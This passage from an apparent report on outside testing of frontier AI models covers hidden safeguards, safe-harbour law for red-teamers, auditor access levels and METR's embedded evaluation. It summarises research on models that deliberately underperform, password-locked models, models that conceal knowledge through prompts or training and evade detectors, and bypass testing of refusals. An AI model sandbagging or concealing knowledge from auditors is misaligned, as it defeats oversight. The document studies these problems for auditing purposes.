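The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. For rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 tasks in each group. Giving both copies the same tasks would usually reduce that number. Detecting a larger cut, to 50%, would take only about 36 tasks in each group.

This assumes that the safeguard acts on every task. If it acts on only some, the number of tasks needed for the test rises steeply, as it does when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests.

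| Share of tasks affected | Overall success rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 290 |
| Half | 75% | 1,090 |
| One in ten | 79% | 25,600 |

With 0.03% of requests affected, a tester who sampled ordinary traffic at random would need almost three billion tasks in each group. A sensible tester would instead choose tasks close to frontier AI development, but Anthropic had given only a few examples of what that covered.

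Hidden safeguards are harder to test for attackers as well as auditors. With a visible filter, attackers can see after one try whether a new wording got through. With a hidden one, they could need hundreds of tasks to check each wording. Secrecy therefore protects the safeguard, but it also keeps auditors from checking it.

Outsiders also had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to compare it with, since Mythos 5 was open only to vetted partners. They couldn't compare Fable 5 with an earlier version either, because the safeguard was there from the first day.

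Statistical tests for whether a model has been swapped, including the one in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), don't solve this because they also need a trusted reference.

A tester could still look for indirect evidence. If Fable 5 clearly beat Opus 4.8 on most programming tasks but did no better on building training systems, a hidden limit would be one explanation. But models are often good at one kind of task and poor at a similar one, so the pattern wouldn't prove that a limit exists.

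*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested how well people can spot deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones, even though it could examine and retrain the models. Methods that used only the models' replies failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Further training consistently restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but people with ordinary accounts can't retrain Fable 5.

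A badly made safeguard might be easier to spot. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The released version didn't increase apparent distress, so testers probably couldn't have relied on that sign to detect the safeguard.

### What outsiders measured

No outside tester seems to have published a measurement of the hidden safeguard, and testers had little time to make one. Anthropic announced the change a day after launch. On 12 June it disabled Fable 5 for all customers after the US government directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The model returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

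Outsiders did measure the visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several testing organisations:

- Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks in its main set of tests, mostly science questions.
- Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score was 93% with Opus 4.8 answering the refused ones and 56% with refusals counted as failures.
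- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, safeguards stepped in on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8.

These figures come from deliberately difficult tests, often on scientific subjects, so they don't contradict Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The testers could publish separate scores because each fallback or refusal left a record, which the hidden safeguard would not have done. But the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers who didn't check the log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

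In a later post on the model's capabilities, thezvi suggested that Anthropic publish scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on every benchmark, along with how often the safeguards activated. This would take little extra work, since Anthropic already runs both models, and would give outsiders some of the comparative data they can't collect themselves.

### The price of visibility

Anthropic acknowledged that visible safeguards would produce more false positives, at least while it improved the filters. Once attackers can tell which requests are blocked, some will reword a forbidden request until it just gets past the filters. To stop them, the company has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

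One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper when Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8. The answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message. The mistaken switch therefore did little harm, and the commenter could report it because it was visible.

False positives can fall over time. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the model's cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though the model still blocked some harmless work as a precaution. This doesn't show whether the filter for AI development also improved. Anthropic's help page lists a narrow set of AI development tasks that Fable models up to 5.2 still block, including designing AI chips.

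### Between hidden and visible

Anthropic now tells API users when it has blocked a request, but gives only a coarse reason. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request comes back with a broad category, such as "bio" or "frontier_llm", and harmless machine-learning work can trigger the latter. An example from AWS, which also sells access to Claude, adds one sentence naming the policy but not the words or ideas that caused the block.

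Coarse reasons solve most of the problem for honest users, who can tell that the answer didn't come from Fable 5 and can lodge an appeal. They solve little of Anthropic's problem. They hide the details of the rule from attackers, but attackers still learn whether each attempt worked, which is the most useful information for finding a way round it.

The company could slow attackers down more by limiting an answer silently and telling the user a day later. An attacker who needs the result of each attempt before making the next would then take almost three years to make 1,000 attempts. But an attacker could also send 1,000 different requests on the same day and read all the results the next morning, so the delay works best alongside limits on accounts. Honest users would also rely on a weakened answer for a day, and might build it into a product before they were told. Giving each organisation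 only a monthly total of limited answers would reveal even less to attackers, but users wouldn't know which answers to redo.

Anthropic could also keep the safeguard hidden from users but open its logs to accredited auditors, who would agree to keep the rules secret. It already required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and replies for 30 days, so the logs would contain much of what auditors need. An auditor could check the 0.03% figure directly. By reading 400 randomly chosen flagged requests, the auditor could estimate the share flagged by mistake to within about five percentage points. With an unrestricted copy of the model, the auditor could also run the 290-task comparison that outsiders couldn't.

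The auditor would have to make sure that the logs were complete. One way is to send test requests from ordinary accounts, without telling the company which ones, and check that every intervention appears in the logs. Customers would also need protection, since the logs would contain their private work.

Forethought expects outside verification to come later and proposes public pledges in the meantime. A company would promise not to alter answers through undisclosed interventions of this kind, and would disclose any others prominently. Employees who saw it break the promise would have clear grounds to report it. Forethought admits this protection is fairly weak. Pledges and audits could both discourage a company from misusing hidden safeguards, but a user like Ready would not learn from either that a particular answer had been weakened.

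## Whether outside testers are allowed to test

Unlike auditors who read a company's logs with its permission, GAO's investigators, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Meta's contractors tested without permission, and all three opened accounts with false details. AI companies' terms of service forbid much of what these testers did, so a company could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. Since 2024 a group of researchers has campaigned for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

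### What the campaign asked for

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) The first is legal protection for good-faith testers. A company would promise not to sue them under US computer-crime or copyright law, waive any terms of service that forbid the testing, and vouch for them if somebody else sued.

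The second commitment is technical. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. It would also set up an appeals process and an independent review of research proposals.

Testers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details private for an agreed time (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. Most existing promises covered only conventional security problems, such as account break-ins. The proposal would extend them to all output that a company's usage policy bans.

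More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. According to the Federation of American Scientists, few had done so almost a year later.

There was some evidence that companies were punishing researchers, but not much. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. Their one full example was the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned repeatedly after he showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Their account of researchers' fears left out anyone too worried to start testing, because it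 came, as they acknowledged, from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead.

Companies responded unevenly. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed stress testing and attacks on its API if testers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a Knight First Amendment Institute post by some of the same researchers. Meta and Anthropic promised to protect security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith, so their promise gives little protection to a tester whose findings embarrass the company.

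### Contracts and computer crime

In the United States, an outside tester faces three main legal risks. One is being sued for breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account agrees to the terms of service. A company would usually struggle to show much financial loss from a few hundred prompts, so the tester is more likely to lose the account than to owe damages.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is more frightening, because it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. It bans accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". If breaking a website's terms counted as either, entering a false birthdate on a site that forbids it could be a crime.

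Two court decisions make that reading much less likely. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way wouldn't violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers therefore faced no risk of prosecution under it. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

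US courts have to follow *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. The sergeant was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, so having a forbidden motive isn't enough. By that reasoning, a customer who asks a chatbot a forbidden question is using a service that the company has opened to them. But the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or only a technical barrier can.

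A tester who returns after a ban has a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company had broken the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. That ruling came before *Van Buren*, but a banned tester who opens a second account would still have reason to worry about it.

Security researchers are less likely to be prosecuted, because the Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A senior department official has called independent research on AI systems "essential" to their safety, according to a HackerOne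 press release. That statement doesn't rule out prosecution, and in October 2025 HackerOne (2025) was still asking the White House science office to help secure clear protection.

A company's safe harbour cannot prevent a prosecution. This matters most for tests of image generators, because in some places producing certain images, such as sexual images of children, is a crime whatever the reason.

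### The request for a copyright exemption

The third risk comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans people from bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, but it was unclear whether it covered, for example, research on a chatbot that discriminates.

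Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academics supported the request and asked to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such work. The Hacking Policy Council's members include two large AI developers, Google and Microsoft, according to *Advocacy and Activism*, a page from the security group disclose.io.

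An app-industry association, the organisations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II opposed the exemption. They argued that it was too broad and could even cover disc players with AI features. They also argued that the real obstacle to the research was terms of service, which the Copyright Office can't change.

In October 2024, the Register largely agreed with that last point and recommended refusing the request. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) considered three barriers that researchers had described.

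| Barrier | Why getting past it probably doesn't break section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Accounts | A person who logs in with valid details hasn't broken the lock, even if they are breaking the terms of service |
| Rate limits | A limit on how fast people can send requests doesn't lock them out, and waiting between requests complies with it |
| Safeguards against harmful output | Countless prompts get through in normal use, and the system doesn't appear to process a bypass differently from any other prompt |

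The Register also found no evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. In one study, researchers left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of their main tests partly because repeated bypass attempts led to suspensions. Southen opened two more Midjourney accounts and finished the project. Both cases showed that companies can obstruct research by controlling their own services, and an exemption wouldn't have changed that. The Register quoted the safe-harbour paper's statement that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions.

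Supporters had argued that fear of legal consequences was itself harmful, and the Hacking Policy Council (2024) pointed to the number of people who had signed the open letter as a sign that legal uncertainty was deterring research. But the U.S. Copyright Office recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that the conditions for one are more likely than not met, and the Register wanted examples of research that section 1201 had deterred. Projects that nobody started are hard to document, but a few anonymous accounts of abandoned projects would have strengthened the case.

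The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these requests, partly disagreed with the Register. It accepted the Register's reasoning about accounts and rate limits, but it thought that using a bypass to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as breaking a lock, and it supported an exemption.

The refusal still helped researchers. The Register pointed out that granting the exemption could have implied that similar testing outside its terms was illegal. The U.S. Copyright Office has now stated in writing that ordinary bypass testing through a valid account is unlikely to violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* describes the outcome as reducing the legal risk without giving the full protection that supporters wanted.

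But courts can still disagree. The Register stressed that the record was thin and that the ruling didn't approve of breaking companies' terms. The Register would also have had "significant reservations" about authorising tests on servers that researchers had no right to use. Unauthorised tests of large models cost companies money, which could make them less willing to offer free or cheap services.

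The Register invited researchers to return with better evidence in the next proceeding, now under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the first comments on ten proposed classes of exemption are due on 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Opponents' comments are due by 22 February 2027 and supporters' replies by 22 March. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

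Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter, that the Register intends to recommend renewing the existing exemption for security research. The new classes Gayed names include captioning, smart TVs and video games, but not AI research. If none of the ten new classes covers AI research, researchers will have to wait for the next proceeding to ask again.

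### What developers' terms forbid

The Register's ruling leaves it mostly to the companies to decide whether outsiders may test their models. The companies' terms were broadly similar in 2025. OpenAI's consumer terms banned users from bypassing rate limits or safety measures, extracting output automatically, and using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's usage policy banned bypassing its safeguards without permission, and its consumer terms banned bots and scripts except through an API key. Google's terms banned bypass attempts outside its own testing programmes and treated creating fake accounts as deceptive conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic also required truthful registration details.

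These rules make sense against fraud and abuse, but they also cover some of the most useful outside tests. For example, to find out how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old, a researcher has to either give a false age or involve a real child.

Companies have made exceptions since the campaign began, including Anthropic's open programme for reporting cybersecurity bypasses in Fable 5. Anthropic's general disclosure policy still limits how much testing researchers can do. According to CyberScoop, the policy defines good-faith research as testing done solely to identify a vulnerability that the tester can report, and Anthropic expects testers to do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. Measuring a failure rate takes more testing than that, because the tester has to continue long after the first failure. Anthropic supports publication but asks testers to coordinate the timing.

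Nobody outside the companies knows how often they suspend researchers. The companies rarely explain individual suspensions, and researchers who want their accounts back have reason to keep quiet. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. In 2026 one company suspended GAO's undercover account, but too late to affect the test. Slater and colleagues lost part of their Petri results because OpenAI blocked requests.

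The risk of losing an account also affects which models people study. Longpre and colleagues report that outside testing is concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's downloadable Llama models, partly because Meta can't suspend someone who runs Llama on their own computer. Many researchers need their commercial accounts for other work, so they may avoid a risky test even if they think it is legal. Longpre and colleagues also warn that researchers who are unsure of the consequences have a reason to choose milder attacks, or to test text instead of images.

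### When an audit looks like distillation

Companies also watch for rivals who use their models for distillation, and a careful auditor can produce almost the same traffic as a distiller. Distillers typically send a very large number of requests, often automatically and in a regular pattern, and may spread them across several accounts to stay within limits.

Angell and colleagues' test for rare failures needed about 3.1 million replies from each model. The models were open-weight, so no provider could object. Through a commercial API that allowed 60 requests a minute, the same test would take about 36 days per model. An auditor who used several accounts to finish sooner would look even more like someone distilling the model.

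A company can sometimes tell auditors from distillers by the content of their requests. Distillers mostly want good answers to ordinary questions, while auditors testing for harmful compliance send dangerous questions and get many refusals. But auditors testing for needless refusals, or for whether the provider has swapped the model, send harmless questions, so they are the most likely to be mistaken for distillers.

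Measures against distillation can obstruct an audit even when no tester's account is suspended. In the copyright proceeding, academics complained that companies had limited purchases of extra usage and withdrawn access to word probabilities. Both steps make it harder to copy a model, but also to detect rare failures and unannounced changes.

An auditor could avoid some of this by registering an API key and an expected number of requests in advance. The company would then know not to treat the volume as suspicious, but it could also identify the auditor's requests and treat them differently.

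### Promises made since 2024

In 2026 HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that any company can adopt and advertise on its HackerOne profile. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them. With a shared text, researchers don't have to interpret a different policy for each company. But the promises CyberScoop describes concern legal action, and researchers also worry about losing their accounts.

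Other arrangements give selected people permission to test. OpenAI vets applicants for its network of outside red-teamers, commissions the work, and chooses its subject and who does it. Some members work as few as five to ten hours a year. A separate programme takes applications from researchers who study safety and misuse. Both programmes can provide valuable access, but the company chooses who takes part.

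The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. The code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

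Companies that sign this chapter agree to give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. With some exceptions, this access includes the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

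They also promise no legal or technical retaliation for testing or for publishing the results, which covers both parts of the 2024 proposal. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, create serious public danger or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, about half as long as the 90 days researchers customarily wait.

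The code's main weakness is that companies choose the evaluators. The promise not to retaliate is most naturally read as covering the people they have accepted, so a journalist or campaign group with an ordinary account probably can't rely on it. The phrase "adequate number" is also vague.

### Telling a tester from an attacker

The companies' best argument for keeping control is that a tester and an attacker can send exactly the same words. Suppose that 1,000 accounts try to get weapons information from a chatbot, and 50 of them belong to genuine testers. If the two groups send the same requests, the company can't identify the testers from the requests. Each account still has only a 5% chance of belonging to a tester, and a rule based on the requests that spared all the testers would also spare the other 950 accounts.

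Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on what testers do, which people can judge afterwards. This works for the legal promise, because a court has months to examine whether a tester reported the flaw, kept the details private and avoided harm. It works less well for accounts, because a company has to decide within seconds whether to release an answer and may have to decide within hours whether to close an account.

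Identity checks would give the company information that the requests don't contain. If the check approved 80% of the 50 testers and wrongly approved 2% of the 950 other people, it would admit 40 testers and 19 others. That is far better than admitting everyone, but almost a third of the approved accounts would still belong to people who weren't testers, and ten testers would be shut out. In practice, the share of wrongly approved accounts might be lower, because few attackers would want to give a company their real names. Attackers who could steal or borrow a researcher's credentials would raise it.

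The harm from approving the wrong person depends on what approval allows. If it only protects an account from suspension, the filters still apply to an attacker's requests. If it also switches the filters off, one mistake could do great harm. Companies therefore have good reason to check identities thoroughly before giving access to a model without safeguards, but much less reason to demand the same checks from someone who wants to test the public product.

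Strict checks exclude some legitimate researchers as well as attackers, because people without a university or employer find it harder to prove who they are. Longpre and colleagues add that contacts inside a company seem to help applicants, and that some applicants never hear back. They propose letting universities, nonprofits or a US government research programme approve testers instead. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The proposal would reduce favouritism by the companies, but each institution would be responsible for misuse through its API keys, so it might turn away unfamiliar applicants or risky projects.

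Verification also makes some tests impossible. GAO couldn't have worked undercover through verified accounts, and researchers can't use accounts registered in their own names to test what happens to a 13-year-old user. For tests like these, the appeals process in the 2024 proposal is more useful than advance approval. A tester could use an ordinary account and reveal their identity only if the company suspended it. They would then show an independent reviewer their test plan and records. The suspension would still interrupt the test.

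## What outside tests miss that tests with the developer's help can find

A tester with an ordinary account sees only the model's replies. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need to examine a model's internal workings, train it further and read the developer's records. Since then, researchers have proposed levels of access for audits, and Anthropic has let a small team of evaluators into its offices. This kind of access can reveal things that questioning the model can't, but the developer has to agree to it and usually keeps some control over what the evaluators publish.

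### What deeper access adds

Internal access covers the weights, the model's activity as it writes, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output. An outsider trying to get past a model's refusals has to guess at a prompt, read the reply and guess again. With gradients, a tester can calculate which changes to the prompt would bring the model closer to answering. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks on a model worked better with access to its internal activity than with questions alone.

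Even a partial view inside the model can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" one time in 10,000 and otherwise with a refusal. A tester who sees only replies needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing "Sure" once, while one who can read the probability of every possible first word needs one request.

Some faults leave no sign in a model's replies. For example, Anthropic had to examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to find out whether it was recognising audits as tests without saying so.

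Further training can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. To study hidden abilities, researchers have built "password-locked" models, which reveal some of their knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password. If the password is eight random letters, an outside tester who tried one a second could need more than 6,000 years to get through the roughly 209 billion possibilities. An auditor who can retrain the model may not need the password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that further training brought back the hidden performance.

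Company documents can show that a company's public claim is misleading, which no reply from the model would reveal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

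### Models that conceal what they know

Auditors rarely know which subjects a model might be hiding. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether hiding one subject leaves traces in a model's writing about other subjects.

The researchers started with three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and made versions that concealed their knowledge of athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. Some versions received instructions to do this in a hidden prompt, and others went through extra training. They avoided dangerous subjects because safety training might already have changed how the models handled them. The researchers then had the concealing models and the ordinary ones write short stories unrelated to the hidden subject, and trained a small model to tell the two sets apart. Half of the test stories came from each kind of model, so random guessing would be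 right 50% of the time.

Concealment by training was easy to detect. The detector was right more than 95% of the time, even when it had learned only from other models hiding other subjects. The extra training had made the stories less fluent and more repetitive, which probably explains most of the detector's accuracy. A developer who trained a model more carefully might leave fewer of these signs.

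Concealment through prompting didn't damage the writing in this way, and the detector was right at most 73% of the time, even after training on stories from the same model. It failed in most cases when tested on a new model and a new subject. Ten computer science students who saw labelled examples first were right 64% of the time, but they agreed with one another so little that their verdict on any single story was almost useless.

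Ashok and colleagues also found that concealment by prompt got harder to detect as models grew, across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. On Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the detector gave every story the same label, even though it had trained on stories from the model it was judging. A larger detector did no better. But concealment by training stayed easy to detect at every Qwen3 size, so the paper's subtitle, *Larger Language Models Are Better Knowledge Concealers*, holds only for concealment by prompt.

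The fall to 50% matters because an auditor can collect many stories. If a detector is right about 63% of stories of either kind, a majority vote over its verdicts on 101 independent stories will be right more than 99% of the time, but at 50%, extra stories don't help.

The larger models may not have been better at concealment. The prompt told them to conceal only one subject, so a model that followed it precisely may have left no trace in its writing about everything else. Other detectors might succeed where this one failed, although an earlier lie-detection method based on a fixed list of yes-or-no questions also did badly, flagging the ordinary Llama3-70B as a concealer.

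A developer could use a few lines of instructions to make a model pretend not to know about a subject. An auditor who works through an API never sees those instructions, and the pretense looks much like real ignorance. Ashok and colleagues therefore want developers to give auditors the weights, so that auditors can question the model without a hidden prompt.

A developer could let an auditor check for this kind of concealment without sharing the model's weights, by offering an interface that passes the auditor's words to the model with nothing added. That would be enough if the auditor could trust that the interface added nothing. Running the weights on the auditor's own computers would remove that doubt, but the auditor would then have to check that the public service uses the same weights.

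### Proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three levels, which they believe match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
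|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and replies | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Full internals and further training | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Even AL1 can give evaluators more access than a customer gets. They can question the model before its release, and sometimes they can also read its written reasoning or use a version without refusals and filters. That version helps them measure what the model is able to do, because filters on the public product can hide an ability from outside testers. Outside testers also start after release, when a dangerous ability may already have done harm.

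Time is often the scarcest of the three. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who gets an odd result on the fourth day has little time to find out whether the model or the test caused it. With more time, evaluators can correct false alarms as well as find dangers they would have missed.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets, misuse a model that has no safeguards, or carry know-how to the next company it evaluates. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and interfaces that let evaluators run internal tests without downloading the weights.

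The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure something different, which is how much an auditor has to take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information and extends the audit from a single system to the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
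- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Auditing the whole company matters because a model can cause harm without reaching customers, for example if the company uses it internally to write code. Outsiders can't test such a model. Staff at METR and Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates to carry out these audits, co-wrote the paper, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

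### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), the deepest access it has announced so far. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as the staff who assess risk for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

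Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

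METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. With a lot of uncertainty, it attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research. An outsider could measure how quickly Anthropic's released models improve, but would have little evidence about how much of that came from using AI in research.

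Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it had described three weeks earlier. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

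A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. Anthropic refused on 4 December, in a letter from White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a company can keep a secret out of publication and still show it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That request seems reasonable, because Anthropic's explanation is a good reason not to publish the evidence but a weaker one for refusing to show it to anyone else who could check METR's work.

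METR published a second review on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside tests couldn't have settled whether they had, because the answer depended on private data about Anthropic's research.

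### What outside tests do better

Casper's argument is strongest for questions about what a model could do. A parent or a bank also needs to know how the product behaves with its filters and hidden instructions in place. Those filters get in the way of a capability test, but an evaluator who tests the model without them learns less about the customer's risk. An outsider's test covers the public product by default, though a good audit could test it too.

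Outsiders also don't need the developer's consent, although the developer may close their accounts. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A company that expects a bad result can refuse a test that needs its consent. GAO didn't have to ask anyone for permission, and CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's help.

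Testing from outside makes it easier to treat all developers alike. GAO could give its investigators the same time limit on four companies' products. METR has six people at Anthropic and no equivalent team at most other developers, so more bad news about Anthropic may only reflect closer inspection. Companies that let evaluators in could even be punished for their openness, if they look worse than companies that keep evaluators out. But outside tests can cover only the products that companies have released.

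An outside tester also decides what to publish and when. Readers can check the 53% in *Fake Friend* against the published prompts, but only Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence. GAO also withheld its techniques, but it made that decision itself.

Some faults still can't be found from outside. Asking more questions won't reveal a well-hidden ability or a private estimate that contradicts a public one. Outside tests are better seen as a check on tests done with the developer's help, since an outsider might quickly get past safeguards that the company described to its auditors as excellent.

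### Evaluators who depend on the company

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to keep working has a reason not to upset it. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its report on a pilot with several AI companies, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with them. It acknowledged that this affected the design of the pilot, which offered companies a "silent exit option", and some smaller decisions, such as setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

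*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the negotiations. According to them, until at least 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish, although both had promised in September to let reviewers work freely. The companies feared that reviewers working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with reviewers, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports.

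The blogger SE Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no, for four main reasons:

- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.
- It doesn't take cash from AI companies for its work, but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars.
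- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

The last reason is the most serious, because more money or new staff wouldn't fix it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but the comparison fails on this point. The small staff matters less if METR chooses narrow questions, as it did in November, but six people can't watch everything a company of that size does.

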